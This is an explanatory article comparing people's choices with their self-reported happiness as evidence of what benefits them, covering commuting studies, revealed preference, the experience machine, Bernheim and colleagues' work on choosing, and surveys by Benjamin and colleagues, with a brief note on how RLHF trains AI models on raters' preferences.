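# Happiness reports and choices as evidence of what benefits people

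## What happiness reports and choices each claim to measure

Researchers and governments who want to know whether something makes people better off have two main kinds of evidence. They can watch what people choose, on the assumption that people mostly pick what is good for them. Or they can ask people how their lives are going and how they feel, and see what raises or lowers the answers. Economists relied on choices for most of the twentieth century. Psychologists developed many of the questions about happiness, and since the 1970s a growing number of economists have used them too. Both groups call these self-reports subjective well-being, whether people give them in a survey or at repeated points through the day.

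The two kinds of evidence often agree, but they can conflict, as in this invented case. Ruth rents a flat fifteen minutes from her office and tells a survey interviewer that her life satisfaction is 8 out of 10. She then buys a larger house with a garden, an hour's drive from work. Nobody pressed her to move, and she could have afforded to stay. A year later she answers 7, though she says she would not go back to the flat. Her choice suggests that the house is better for her, but her reports suggest that she was better off in the flat.

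Stutzer and Frey (2008), in *Stress That Doesn't Pay*, found a similar pattern in a German survey that has returned to the same households since 1984. Standard economic theory predicts that people accept a longer commute only if better pay or a better or cheaper home makes up for it, so commuting time should have no systematic relation to how well off people are. Stutzer and Frey tested this by estimating u = α + βD + ε, where u is reported life satisfaction and D is commuting time. The theory implies that β is zero, but their estimate was negative. In the raw averages, people who travelled ten minutes or less each way rated their lives at 7.23, and people who travelled more than thirty minutes rated theirs at 6.99. Longer commutes also went with lower satisfaction among people who had changed their job or home and so had a chance to choose again. The 0.24-point gap is small, and the test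 assumes that reported satisfaction measures how well off people are, which a defender of choices would not accept. The study is therefore decent evidence that reports and choices disagree, but much weaker evidence about which of them is wrong.

### Choices and preferences

Preference satisfaction is the extent to which a person gets what they prefer. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so economists infer them. They call a preference revealed if they infer it from what someone actually chooses, and stated if they infer it from what someone says they would choose.

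The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a price change had left that consumer better off. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, A is revealed preferred to B. After prices change, the shopper is better off if they can still afford the old basket but buy a different one. They are worse off if they could have afforded the new basket at the old prices but bought the old one instead. If neither condition holds, the two purchases do not show whether the price change helped or hurt the shopper.

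This method needs no access to anyone's mind, but it yields only a ranking. Ruth's purchase shows that she ranked a house with a long drive above a flat with a short one, but not how much she preferred the house or whether she minds the drive. The ranking also reflects the options as she understood them on the day she signed, so if she pictured the garden vividly and the traffic hardly at all, that mistake affects the ranking.

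Stated preferences are useful where there is no purchase to observe, as with cleaner air or an unbuilt road, but respondents don't have to act on their answers. A stated preference is a claim about what someone would choose, and it's easy to confuse with a happiness report. "I would take the house" and "I am satisfied with my life in the house" answer different questions, and Ruth could sincerely say the first but not the second.

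### Questions about life satisfaction

Life satisfaction, also called an evaluative measure, is a person's overall judgement of their life, usually given as a number from 0 to 10. The closest thing to a standard wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that advises national statistics offices. Its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) gives the question as: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Zero means "not at all satisfied" and 10 means "completely satisfied". The OECD tells interviewers that they want a considered judgement, not the respondent's current mood. It also tells survey designers to put the question near the start and away from items on health or household finances, which could influence the answer.

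The same short module has two other questions, one about how worthwhile people feel the things they do in their lives are and one about how much pain they have felt over the past seven days. If a survey has room for only one question, the OECD wants it to be the satisfaction question.

Cantril's ladder is the main alternative. Hadley Cantril, an American social researcher, had interviewers show people a picture of a ladder whose top stood for the best possible life for them and whose bottom stood for the worst. They then asked, "Where on the ladder do you feel you personally stand at the present time?" *Study Cantril (1965)*, in the World Database of Happiness, records 18,653 respondents in 14 countries around 1960. Gallup, the polling company, now uses a version with steps numbered from 0 to 10 in its World Poll of more than 150 countries, and the annual World Happiness Report ranks countries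 by the answers.

The ladder and the satisfaction question may not be interchangeable, though people often treat them that way. Lund University described an experiment with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom in which the ladder often made people think of wealth and power. If that holds more widely, a high rung partly reflects where a person thinks they rank. Ruth might rate herself a step higher on the ladder when she buys the house and a point lower on satisfaction in the same year.

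### Feelings during the day

Experienced affect, which neither question measures, is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. It is the older of the two ideas. Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham and to Francis Edgeworth, a Victorian economist who defined a person's happiness over a period as the sum of their momentary pleasures and pains. If u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t, happiness from time 0 to time T is the integral of u(t) over that interval.

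People apparently can't do this sum in their heads when an interviewer asks them to look back. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and other psychologists, participants held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius and rated their pain throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. The average rating rose from 4.0 after ten seconds to 8.4 after a minute, then fell to about 6.5 over another thirty seconds as the experimenters warmed the water by one degree. When participants judged such episodes afterwards, they gave great weight to the worst moment and the end, and none to how long the pain had lasted. This gives researchers a reason to record feelings as they happen.

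Experience sampling is the direct way to measure how people feel from moment to moment. Participants carry a device that prompts them several times a day to record where they are, what they are doing, who is with them, and how far they feel happy, angry, tired and so on. Because they answer on the spot, their reports depend little on memory. The method is demanding and expensive, which makes it hard to use on large samples of the population.

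The day reconstruction method is the diary-based substitute, which Kahneman, Krueger, Schkade and colleagues (2004) introduced in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*. It has three steps:

- Respondents write a diary of the previous day, dividing it into episodes.
- For each episode they note when it began and ended, what they were doing, where they were and who was with them.
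- They then rate how strongly they had each of a list of feelings during that episode, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much").

The research team tried this on 909 employed women in Texas. Tiredness followed almost the same curve over the day as in a separate experience sampling study, with a low around noon, which is some evidence that the diary gives similar results to sampling. The team also computed net affect for each activity, which is the average of three positive feelings minus the average of six negative ones. Of nineteen activities, the morning commute ranked last at 2.09, compared with 2.68 for work and 4.15 for socialising after work. Commuters who had company felt no worse than the average for the whole day, so the drive may be unpleasant partly because people make it alone. The study covered one day in the lives of one group of women, so the exact ranking may not hold for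 other people.

The Texas study also shows that "happiness report" is too broad a term. Net affect over the day correlated only 0.38 with life satisfaction. Household income, education and marital status predicted satisfaction better than they predicted affect, while how people spent their time predicted affect better. Ruth's pride in her home could therefore keep her life satisfaction high even if traffic makes her unhappy for two hours on most weekdays.

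### Evidence of benefit and benefit itself

Claiming that choices or happiness reports are evidence of what benefits people is different from claiming that benefit consists in getting what one prefers or in being happy. A doctor who takes a cough as evidence of pneumonia doesn't think that pneumonia consists in coughing. Arguments about happiness surveys often confuse the two kinds of claim.

A view about what benefits people does not determine which evidence to use. Someone can think that benefit consists in happiness and still rely on choices, because people generally know what they enjoy. A speaker in a transcript from Brookings (2012), the Washington research institute, recalled that economists held that you could judge from people's choices what made them happy. Someone can also think that benefit consists in preference satisfaction and still consult happiness reports, since being happy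 is among the things most people want. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, points out that a person could hold that well-being is a matter of preferences and also accept that happiness surveys measure happiness perfectly well.

People who collect happiness data usually don't claim to measure everything that benefits a person. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) treats subjective well-being as one component of a wider well-being that also includes income, health, safety and social connections. Kahneman and Krueger say their measures capture people's perceptions of their experiences, "not their utility as economists typically conceive of it". Philosophers do take positions on what benefit consists in, such as pleasure (hedonism), getting what one wants (desire theories) or judging one's own life favourably (life-satisfaction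 theories).

This distinction affects what we can conclude from Ruth's 7. If benefit consists in feeling good, her purchase relied on a forecast of how she would feel, and her later reports can show that the forecast was wrong. If benefit consists in getting what she prefers, a lower number does not by itself show any loss. It would matter if it indicated that she had misjudged the drive and would have chosen otherwise with full knowledge. Her refusal to move back is evidence against that, though not decisive, since moving is expensive and she may not want to admit a mistake. It is much easier to justify using a report to correct her estimate of what she herself cares about than using it to replace what she cares about with happiness.

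### How economists left happiness and came back

Bentham and Edgeworth took utility to mean pleasure and expected, at least in principle, to measure it. The British economist Lionel Robbins did most to end that expectation. In *An Essay on the Nature & Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he set out to establish what economics was about and how far it could serve "as a basis for political practice". As Plant summarises his position, economists could not measure the size of people's feelings and did not need to. They wanted to explain how people act when resources are scarce, and for that they only had to assume that each person has a stable ordering of preferences. Robbins also held that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's was a value judgement, which no observation could settle.

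Many economists resisted at first, but his view won, and Samuelson's work on revealed preference showed how much they could do with choices alone. The Brookings speaker recalled students of the time learning that nobody could compare happiness between people and that by and large nobody needed to, which "kept us quiet for quite a while."

Happiness surveys came back into economics in the 1970s. Kahneman and Krueger single out a 1974 paper in which Richard Easterlin examined whether economic growth goes with greater happiness. He later found that average reported happiness in Japan did not rise between 1958 and 1987, although real income grew fivefold. Some economists took this as a discovery about income, while others took it as a reason to distrust the surveys. The literature stayed small for two decades. Kahneman and Krueger counted four economics papers using data on self-reported life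 satisfaction or happiness in 1991–1995 and more than 100 in 2001–2005. The number grew partly because economists changed their minds about choices, as behavioural economists gathered evidence that people choose inconsistently and fail to learn from experience. By 2023 close to 90% of OECD countries collected life satisfaction data in nationally representative household surveys, though few had done so in their official statistics ten years earlier.

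Choices are now also used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training conversational AI models. Human raters compare two or more responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those picks, then adjust the AI model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. This makes the raters' immediate preferences the working standard of a good response.

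### Three questions for the evidence

If people nearly always choose what they expect to make them happier, and their expectations are right, cases like Ruth's are rare and it hardly matters whether a government or developer follows choices or happiness reports. Researchers can check how often the two disagree by asking people about both, or by measuring well-being after people have chosen.

A drop in Ruth's reported happiness from 8 to 7 might mean that her life got worse, that she was tired when the interviewer called, or that she now has higher standards for an 8. Economists also dispute whether one person's 7 means the same as another's, and without some answer, the averages in the German commuting data are hard to interpret.

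If Ruth's happiness reports disagree with her choice, she may act on that herself by moving. A transport ministry could cite reports like hers to justify a faster train, which would leave her choice alone, or to justify restricting houses at the edge of the city, which would limit it. An AI developer could train a model to give users something other than what they pick, because users who get what they pick report feeling worse a month later. People who agree about all the data could still disagree about whether the ministry or the developer has the right to do these things.

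## Arguments about what makes choices or feelings evidence of benefit

The three main philosophical accounts of benefit each put different data closest to benefit itself:

- On the preference-satisfaction (or desire) account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Choices matter most, because they show what people want. Happiness reports matter less directly. They show whether people got one thing that nearly everybody wants, and sometimes they suggest that someone chose by mistake.
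- Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse in themselves. Money and friendship help only by changing how people feel. Experienced affect therefore comes closest to measuring benefit, and choices matter only as forecasts of it.
- On the life-satisfaction account, a considered answer to the 0-to-10 question is the nearest thing to benefit itself. Some versions also require the person's judgement of their life to rest on true beliefs, which a survey can't check.

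Ruth's purchase, her mood in traffic and her 7 out of 10 are therefore each the best evidence according to one account and indirect evidence according to the others. People who accept happiness data disagree about whether satisfaction or feeling is the better measure, but on either view a choice can be a mistake. It is harder to see how a choice could mislead on the preference account, which economists have mostly relied on.

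### Preferences as evidence of welfare

In a cost-benefit analysis, government economists estimate what people would pay for a project's effects and compare the total with the cost. This treats welfare as preference satisfaction, and willingness to pay as a sign of what people prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare can't be preference satisfaction, because people often want things for someone else's sake, and people with false beliefs can want what is worse for them.

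They still defend much of what welfare economists do. They argue that economists need only reliable indicators of welfare, not a theory of what it consists in, and that preferences are reliable indicators when people care about their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman also criticises attempts to define welfare in terms of preferences.

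Being a good judge requires both knowing the facts and weighing them well, so there are three conditions in all, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

Choices are self-interested less often than it might seem. Suppose Ruth bought the house so that her father could live with her. The price she paid then reflects what she would give up for his comfort and hers together, so we can't tell from it how much she herself benefits. The same problem arises when someone would pay to protect a forest they will never visit. Choices between brands of shoes are probably self-interested enough to be evidence of benefit to the chooser, but choices about housing, care and giving often aren't.

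Ruth may also have been badly informed, since she pictured the garden and hardly thought about the traffic. Many behavioural economists respond by trying to work out what a person would have preferred without the error, an approach that Hausman has endorsed and that critics call preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects that this presupposes a rational agent inside each person, whose preferences stay the same whatever the context. If Ruth wants the house when she views it on a Sunday in June but not when she views it on a wet Tuesday, though she knows the same facts on both days, it isn't clear that either preference is the true one. The objection doesn't apply to simple mistakes of fact, such as believing that the drive takes thirty minutes when it takes an hour.

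Even if Ruth has the facts right, she might misjudge how much an hour's drive will wear her down after a year of it. This is the hardest condition to test, because to find out whether people judge their own interests well, economists need evidence of those interests other than people's choices. Happiness reports are an obvious candidate, but using them this way requires already trusting them to some degree. Hausman and McPherson say that welfare economics is independent of any philosophical theory of well-being. That seems right for ordinary cases, since nobody needs a theory to see that a man who buys a useless cancer remedy has judged badly. It is less convincing in Ruth's case, because the theories disagree about whether she made a mistake.

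Some philosophers deny that preferences are only evidence of what benefits people. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the view that welfare consists in getting what one would prefer with adequate information. If that is right, a low happiness score is only a reason to check whether the person was adequately informed. If they were, the score is no reason to doubt that getting what they preferred benefited them. But if preferences and happiness scores are both only evidence of welfare, a low score can outweigh even an informed preference.

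### The experience machine

Happiness data would be the clearest evidence of benefit if hedonism were true, since an accurate record of feelings would then be a record of benefit. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick published a thought experiment that many philosophers took as a decisive objection to hedonism. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes on their brains. He asked whether someone should plug in for life.

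Nozick presumed that most people would refuse to plug into his experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the scenario to 79 students, and about 84% preferred reality. Someone inside the machine could give the top score at every experience-sampling prompt and rate their life 10 out of 10. If that life is worse for them than a real life with lower scores, the scores leave out something that matters.

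This would count against any theory on which only mental states matter, including a life-satisfaction theory that ignores whether people's judgements about their lives are true. Standard desire theories mostly avoid this problem, because people who want contact with reality don't get it in the machine. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that these theories imply that the minority who want to plug into the machine would be better off in it.

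The argument also needs a step from "most people refuse" to "reality is good for people". The refusals don't entail this conclusion, just as the popularity of wealth doesn't show that everyone ought to value it. The more plausible version is an inference to the best explanation, that people care about reality because contact with it is good for them. Critics have therefore looked for other explanations of the refusals.

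Some people refuse the experience machine because they don't accept the terms of the thought experiment. Of the students who turned the machine down in Weijers's survey, 34% resisted some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break. Others said that they had responsibilities to other people, which is a good reason to stay out but not evidence of what is good for the person deciding. In a 2018 study by Löhr, failures to imagine the scenario as described affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did.

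Critics have argued most strongly that people refuse to enter the experience machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87% would stay if real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50% would stay if it meant being a millionaire in Monaco. The prison figure comes from only 24 students, and preferring a pleasant illusion to prison does little to show that reality doesn't matter to people. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, since most people should have chosen to leave if they were strongly attached to reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that status quo bias and risk aversion may influence these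 decisions.

The reversal has its own bias, however, because staying in the machine is now the status quo. *Experience machine experiments* also notes Basil Smith's argument that people may want to stay to keep their existing relationships. That would be a sensible reason rather than a bias.

Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether by asking students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine. This time 54.5% of the students recommended the machine. Weijers concluded that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

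Rowland objected that Boris's two lives differ in pleasure as well as in reality, so someone who values both pleasure and reality could still recommend the machine. He rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 respondents chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine safer or more pleasant.

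The encyclopedia calls the lack of a "both are equal" option a serious mistake. It adds that nobody can be completely sure hedonism is true, so even someone nearly sure of it should choose reality when they can do so without losing any pleasure. Rowland had partly anticipated this objection by asking people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and most explained that reality matters in itself. His study is decent evidence that people give reality some weight, though it can't show how much. Together with the other two experiments, it suggests that many people would give up contact with reality for enough extra pleasure, but not if they gained no pleasure by it.

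So the experience machine is an objection to the claim that feelings are the whole of welfare, but it gives little reason to distrust what a commuter or a patient says about a real day. A good score is weaker evidence of benefit when it depends on a false belief. Shelly Kagan, another American philosopher, described a businessman who is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. He would give the same survey answers as a man whose family and colleagues were sincere. Hedonists can reply, as Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer do about similar comparisons, that moral judgements distort our sense of which life is better for the person living it. This may explain some of our reaction to the businessman, but it is harder to believe that it explains all of it, because he is the victim.

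### When choosing changes what people get

A choice can be misleading evidence of what benefits the chooser even when she is informed, competent and attending to her own interests. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, call this the non-comparability problem. It arises when people care about the experience of choosing as well as what they end up with.

Their example, taken from the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, is Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. Norma is selfish and would love to have all of it. But she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she splits the money equally whenever the decision is hers. She would most like someone else to decide and give her everything.

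The 2024 version of the paper has a formula for this. Let X be the set of options open to Norma and x the one she ends up with. Her utility is

U(X, x) = u(x) − [max v(y) − v(x)],

where u(x) is how much she likes the outcome itself, v(x) is how virtuous it is, and the maximum runs over every option y in X. The term in brackets is a penalty for ending up with anything other than the most virtuous option open to her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that u is 10 for getting everything and 5 for an equal split, while v is 0 for getting everything and 8 for an equal split.

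| What happens | Norma's utility |
|---|---|
| She chooses to take everything | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| She chooses the equal split | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Someone else imposes the equal split | 5 |
| Someone else gives her everything, with no alternative | 10 |

When Norma decides, the equal split is worth 5 to her and taking everything is worth 2, so she splits. A planner who looks only at this choice will conclude that she is better off with an equal split and impose one, which gives her 5 when she could have had 10.

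Asking Norma whether she wants to delegate the decision doesn't help. If she delegates to someone she knows will give her everything, she has still passed up a fair split, so the penalty applies. Delegation is then worth 2 to her, and she declines. She can't get the 10 through any choice, because the penalty applies whenever she could have chosen the fair split.

More choice data won't reveal this. In the formula, Norma always picks the option with the highest total of u and v, which is 13 for the equal split and 10 for taking everything. Suppose Nora feels no guilt but likes fairness, so her u is 13 for an equal split and 10 for everything, and her v is 0 for both. She always makes the same choices as Norma, but she really would be better off if the planner imposed an equal split. More generally, an economist can add to a person's utility any amount W(X) that depends only on which options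 are open, without changing any choice. Choices from one set of options therefore can't show whether someone would be better off facing a different set.

Economists have tried to get around this by offering people money to avoid decisions. If someone is indifferent between receiving $2 and making a decision that will earn them $3, economists usually infer that deciding costs them $1. This assumes that opting out causes no feelings of its own. Bernheim and colleagues prove that this assumption cannot be tested with data on choices, even choices about which choices to face. They also see little psychological reason to believe it, since a person who can feel anxious about choosing a dish can also feel anxious about choosing the restaurant.

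People seem to value autonomy, but nobody can choose to have none, since making that choice exercises it. So people's choices can't show how they would feel if a government removed some of their options. For example, if a ministry banned new houses at the edge of Ruth's city, her past purchases would be poor evidence of how much losing that option mattered to her.

### Reports to describe feelings, choices to rank them

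Asking Norma how she feels gets around the problem, because her answer covers both the money and the guilt. But Bernheim and colleagues don't think a single happiness score is good enough. They imagine Norman, who rates his hunger at 3 and his fatigue at 6, with higher numbers for better states. If he then rates his happiness at 4 and his satisfaction at 5, he has put twice as much weight on hunger as on fatigue in the first answer, and twice as much on fatigue as on hunger in the second. The weights depend on which word the question uses, and nothing about the word "happiness" makes its weights the right ones for judging how well off he is. They call this the aggregation problem.

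Their remedy uses reports to describe feelings and choices to weigh them:

1. For each option in a set of decisions, people report the feelings that they have or expect to have, such as guilt, pride and financial satisfaction.
2. Economists estimate from the choices people make how much weight each feeling carries.
3. People report the same feelings about outcomes that someone else imposes on them, and economists use the estimated weights to judge how good each outcome is for them.

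Norma's choices would show that she gives up money to avoid guilt, and her reports would show that she feels guilty only when she makes the decision herself. From both, an economist could work out that she is best off when someone else gives her the whole sum.

Bernheim and colleagues tried this online, with 2,740 participants in the 2024 version. Participants divided small sums with a partner, for example choosing between $2 each and $2.50 for themselves and nothing for the partner. In some rounds a computer imposed one of the same divisions instead, and in others participants could take a payment to avoid the decision without the partner finding out. They rated seven feelings from 1 to 5, including happiness and overall satisfaction.

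By the estimated weights, participants were better off when the computer imposed a given division, without showing the alternative, than when they picked it themselves. The difference was larger for the selfish divisions, so choices overstated how much participants gained from fairness. In some cases choices favored the fair division even though participants would have been better off if the computer had assigned them the selfish one. Guilt, pride and the other feelings helped predict choices even after the economists had accounted for happiness and satisfaction.

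The stakes were a few dollars, and participants may have adjusted their ratings to justify the choice they had just made, although one version of the study collected ratings before the choice. The results do not show that people generally prefer others to decide for them. In a separate survey about measures such as penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early, people expected to feel better and benefit more if taking part was voluntary.

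A deeper difficulty is that the method assumes people ultimately care only about their own mental states. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Nozick's experience machine as the standard objection. If Norma wants her friend to be well off, and not just to feel that she has treated him well, no list of her feelings will fully capture what she wants. The method seems most useful when the issue is how a decision feels, and less useful when people care about things they don't experience.

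### When each kind of evidence should win

Hardship can distort a person's choices and happiness reports at the same time. A woman whose family has never let her take a job may, over the years, stop wanting one, turn down an offer, and tell an interviewer that her life is an 8 out of 10. Philosophers call preferences like hers adaptive. Her choice and her report agree, but this is only weak evidence that not working benefits her, because the same lack of options shaped both. A hedonist may say that there is nothing to correct if she truly feels well, but someone who thinks she has only lowered her standard for an 8 will disagree. Better evidence would come from women in similar families who did take jobs, and from facts about her health and income that don't depend on her expectations.

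Where none of this applies, we should presume that choices show what benefits people, under the conditions that Hausman and McPherson describe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a similar working presumption in *Behavioral welfare economics*: regulators should respect choices that mainly affect the chooser if the chooser has adequate information and is sufficiently free of bias. Evidence that the choice makes the person's life go worse, for instance through early death or serious illness, can rebut the presumption. Choices should also take precedence over happiness reports when people knowingly accept less happiness for something else they value, such as hard work on a book or the truth about a marriage.

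Happiness reports are better evidence of benefit than choices when people chose by predicting how they would feel and the reports come from people living with the result. They are also better evidence when someone other than the person affected will decide, as with Norma, or when there was no real choice to observe. Reports should count for less if a good score may depend on a false belief.

Both sets of conditions apply to Ruth's case. If she moved mainly because she expected to be happier, and if her drop from 8 to 7 is real, her report should outweigh her purchase as evidence of whether the house benefits her, regardless of what anyone may then do about it. If she knew what the drive would be like and wanted a garden anyway, her purchase is the better evidence. A survey that asked her before she moved which home she would choose and which she expected to make her happier would help distinguish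 these two possibilities.

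## Surveys that ask people both what they would choose and what would make them happier

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked 2,699 people in the United States which option they would choose and which they expected to make them happier. Economists often use happiness surveys as a substitute for choices, on the reasoning that the surveys show what people would choose if they could predict how each option would make them feel. This holds only if people are trying to maximise the well-being they would report. To test whether they are, the economists compared people's choices with their anticipated well-being, meaning the well-being they predicted they would report under each option. Each person makes both judgements with the same information, so a bad forecast can't explain a difference between them.

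### The 2012 scenarios

Three groups took part:

- 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, who filled in a paper questionnaire.
- 1,000 adults, a nationally representative sample, who answered by telephone.
- 633 students at Cornell University.

The economists wrote 13 scenarios with two options each. One scenario offered two jobs that differed only in hours and pay. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep on a work night. The second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours that allowed only around 6 hours of sleep. Respondents said which job they thought would give them a happier life as a whole, and which they thought they would choose. The telephone group heard only this scenario.

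Some of the other scenarios came from research on happiness, such as a choice between low rent and a short commute. Others set something enjoyable against a duty. The economists also asked a separate group of students to list the most important decisions they had made, then wrote scenarios about choosing between a sociable college and a selective one, and between following an interest and pursuing a practical career. As a check on the method, they included a choice between a free apple and a free orange. Since little but enjoyment is at stake, the fruit people would choose should nearly always be the one they say would make them happier.

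All these choices were hypothetical, and people might choose differently if offered a real salary. But the choice and happiness questions took the same form, so differences between the answers can't be due to only one question having real consequences.

### How often choice and anticipated well-being matched

The two answers matched 83 percent of the time on average, ranging from well below 50 percent to above 95 percent across scenarios and versions of the questionnaire. The table shows some of the results in percentages. The student figures leave out people who expected no difference in happiness.

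| Option A or option B | Group | Same answer to both questions | Chose A but expected to be happier with B | Chose B but expected to be happier with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay or more sleep | Telephone | 92 | 7 | 1 |
| Higher pay or more sleep | Denver | 87 | 12 | 1 |
| Higher pay or more sleep | Students | 75 | 23 | 1 |
| Higher pay or being around friends | Denver | 84 | 14 | 2 |
| Low rent or short commute | Denver | 84 | 11 | 5 |
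| Selective or sociable college | Students | 75 | 22 | 3 |
| Practical career or personal interest | Students | 62 | 35 | 3 |
| Apple or orange | Students | 95 | 2 | 3 |

In almost all the mismatches for the jobs, people chose more money over what they expected to make them happier. Carelessness alone would have produced about as many mismatches in each direction, as happened with the fruit. The commuting scenario is the closest to Ruth's case. In it, 11 percent of the Denver patients chose the cheaper home although they expected to be happier with the shorter drive. The same choice would explain Ruth's lower score.

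Money had more weight in choice than in anticipated well-being in all seven scenarios that involved it, though in one of them the gap among the Denver patients was too small to rule out chance. This matters for a common way of pricing things that nobody sells, such as quieter streets. Economists estimate how much a quieter street raises life satisfaction and divide by how much extra income raises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quieter street adds 0.2 points and an extra £1,000 a year adds 0.1, so the street is worth £2,000 a year. If people gave money twice as much weight in their choices as in their happiness, they would pay only £1,000. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that prices from happiness data may be higher than what people would really pay. They add that this depends on how closely the hypothetical choices and predicted feelings in their surveys match real ones.

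The students' answers also bear on Easterlin's puzzle of flat happiness scores in growing economies, including the United States. In a pilot question, most students said they would choose to be born in 1990 rather than 1950 and would be happier if they were. Among those whose answers differed, more chose 1990 while expecting to be happier if born in 1950 than the reverse. Some people apparently think they are better off in a richer, later period without thinking it makes them happier. If that is common, growth could have given people things they wanted even though happiness scores stayed flat.

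### Checks on the mismatches

People asked both questions might give the same answer twice to look consistent, or give different answers because they assume that two questions call for two answers. To test for these effects, the economists asked some respondents only one question each. The average difference between the share who would choose an option and the share who expected to be happier with it fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. About a third of the original difference may therefore come from asking both questions together, but most of it remains.

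Random error could also produce mismatches. People may find it harder to predict their happiness than their choices, and people who guess are equally likely to pick either option. More guessing on the happiness question would pull its answers towards an even split in every scenario. In the Denver data, the choice answers were nearer to an even split in three scenarios and the happiness answers in two others, so a constant difference in error between the two questions doesn't fit the results.

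The 83 percent figure may be too high. Some Denver patients compared a career that would leave a lasting legacy with one that had a higher income, at three different levels of that income. Among patients whose answers moved consistently towards the higher-income career as its income rose, an average of 12 percent gave mismatched answers at any one level, but 22 percent did so at one or more levels. A single scenario tests only one trade-off, so it misses people who would give up happiness in a different one.

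### What people wanted besides happiness

To learn what else drove the choices, the economists had the students compare the two options on eleven further aspects of life, including health, family happiness, social status and sense of purpose. They then estimated a regression of the form

C = β₀H + β₁X₁ + … + β₁₁X₁₁ + ε,

where C is how strongly a student would choose one option over the other, H is how much happier they expected to be with it, the Xs are the other aspects and ε is whatever the model leaves out. If students cared about nothing but their own happiness, every coefficient except β₀ would be zero. The data clearly ruled this out.

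Students' own happiness had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.46. Sense of purpose was next at 0.12, followed by control over one's life and family happiness at 0.08 each, and social status at 0.06. Happiness alone accounted for 38 percent of the variation in choices, the other eleven aspects accounted for 21 percent, and all twelve together accounted for 41 percent. The other aspects added little because they overlap with happiness. Students who expected more purpose or control from an option mostly expected to be happier with it too.

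Happiness mattered less in some decisions than the average suggests. In the choice between interest and career, happiness alone accounted for 24 percent of the variation, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37 percent. For the apple and the orange, the figures were 56 and 58 percent. Most decisions are probably more like choosing a fruit, so people may usually choose what they expect to make them happiest. But that assumption is weaker for housing, work and education, where governments and researchers want guidance.

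Random error in the students' ratings could have distorted these coefficients, so 230 students answered the survey again weeks or months later to show how much a person's answers varied by chance. The economists then corrected the estimates with a method that adds more random noise to the data, records how the coefficients change, and uses that pattern to estimate what they would be with no noise. The coefficient on happiness rose to 0.59, and those on purpose, control, family happiness and status also rose slightly. Important motives missing from the list would be harder to correct for. Benjamin and colleagues think such omissions probably exaggerate the role of happiness, because if a missing motive makes people both happier and more inclined to choose an option, its effect on choice would be counted as an effect of happiness.

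### A real decision by medical students

Choices between hypothetical jobs are weak evidence of how people weigh things up when they must live with the result. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin et al., 2014) examines a choice that people had actually made. After graduating, American medical students enter a residency, which is three to seven years of training in a specialty. They interview at several programmes and send a ranking of them to the National Resident Matching Program, while the programmes rank the students. An algorithm then assigns students to programmes.

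This setting is about as good as economists can hope for when inferring preferences from choices. Students deliberate for months and get plenty of advice. The algorithm is designed so that students do best by ranking programmes honestly. Neither other students nor the programmes see the rankings, so students have little reason to show off. The team surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools after the deadline but before anyone knew the result. The typical student answered 11 days after submitting a ranking.

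The economists wanted to know the students' trade-off rates, that is, how much of one good a person would give up for a unit of another. They estimated these from choices and from anticipated well-being in the same way:

1. Students listed their top four programmes in the order they had submitted.
2. They rated each programme from 1 to 100 for how happy they would feel on a typical day there, how satisfied they would be with their life as a whole, and where it would put them on Cantril's ladder.
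3. On the same scale, they rated each programme on nine features: prestige, social life, location, anxiety, stress, how worthwhile life would seem, career prospects, control over life, and how much a partner would like it.
4. The economists estimated the weights on the nine features that best explained the submitted rankings. They then did the same for the rankings that the happiness, life satisfaction and ladder ratings implied.

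Their model gives each programme a score βX + ε, where X holds its ratings on the features divided by 100, β holds the weights, and ε is a random term. A student ranks the programme with the higher score above the other. If two programmes differ by d on a single feature with weight β, the chance that the student ranks the better one higher is

P = e^(βd) / (1 + e^(βd)).

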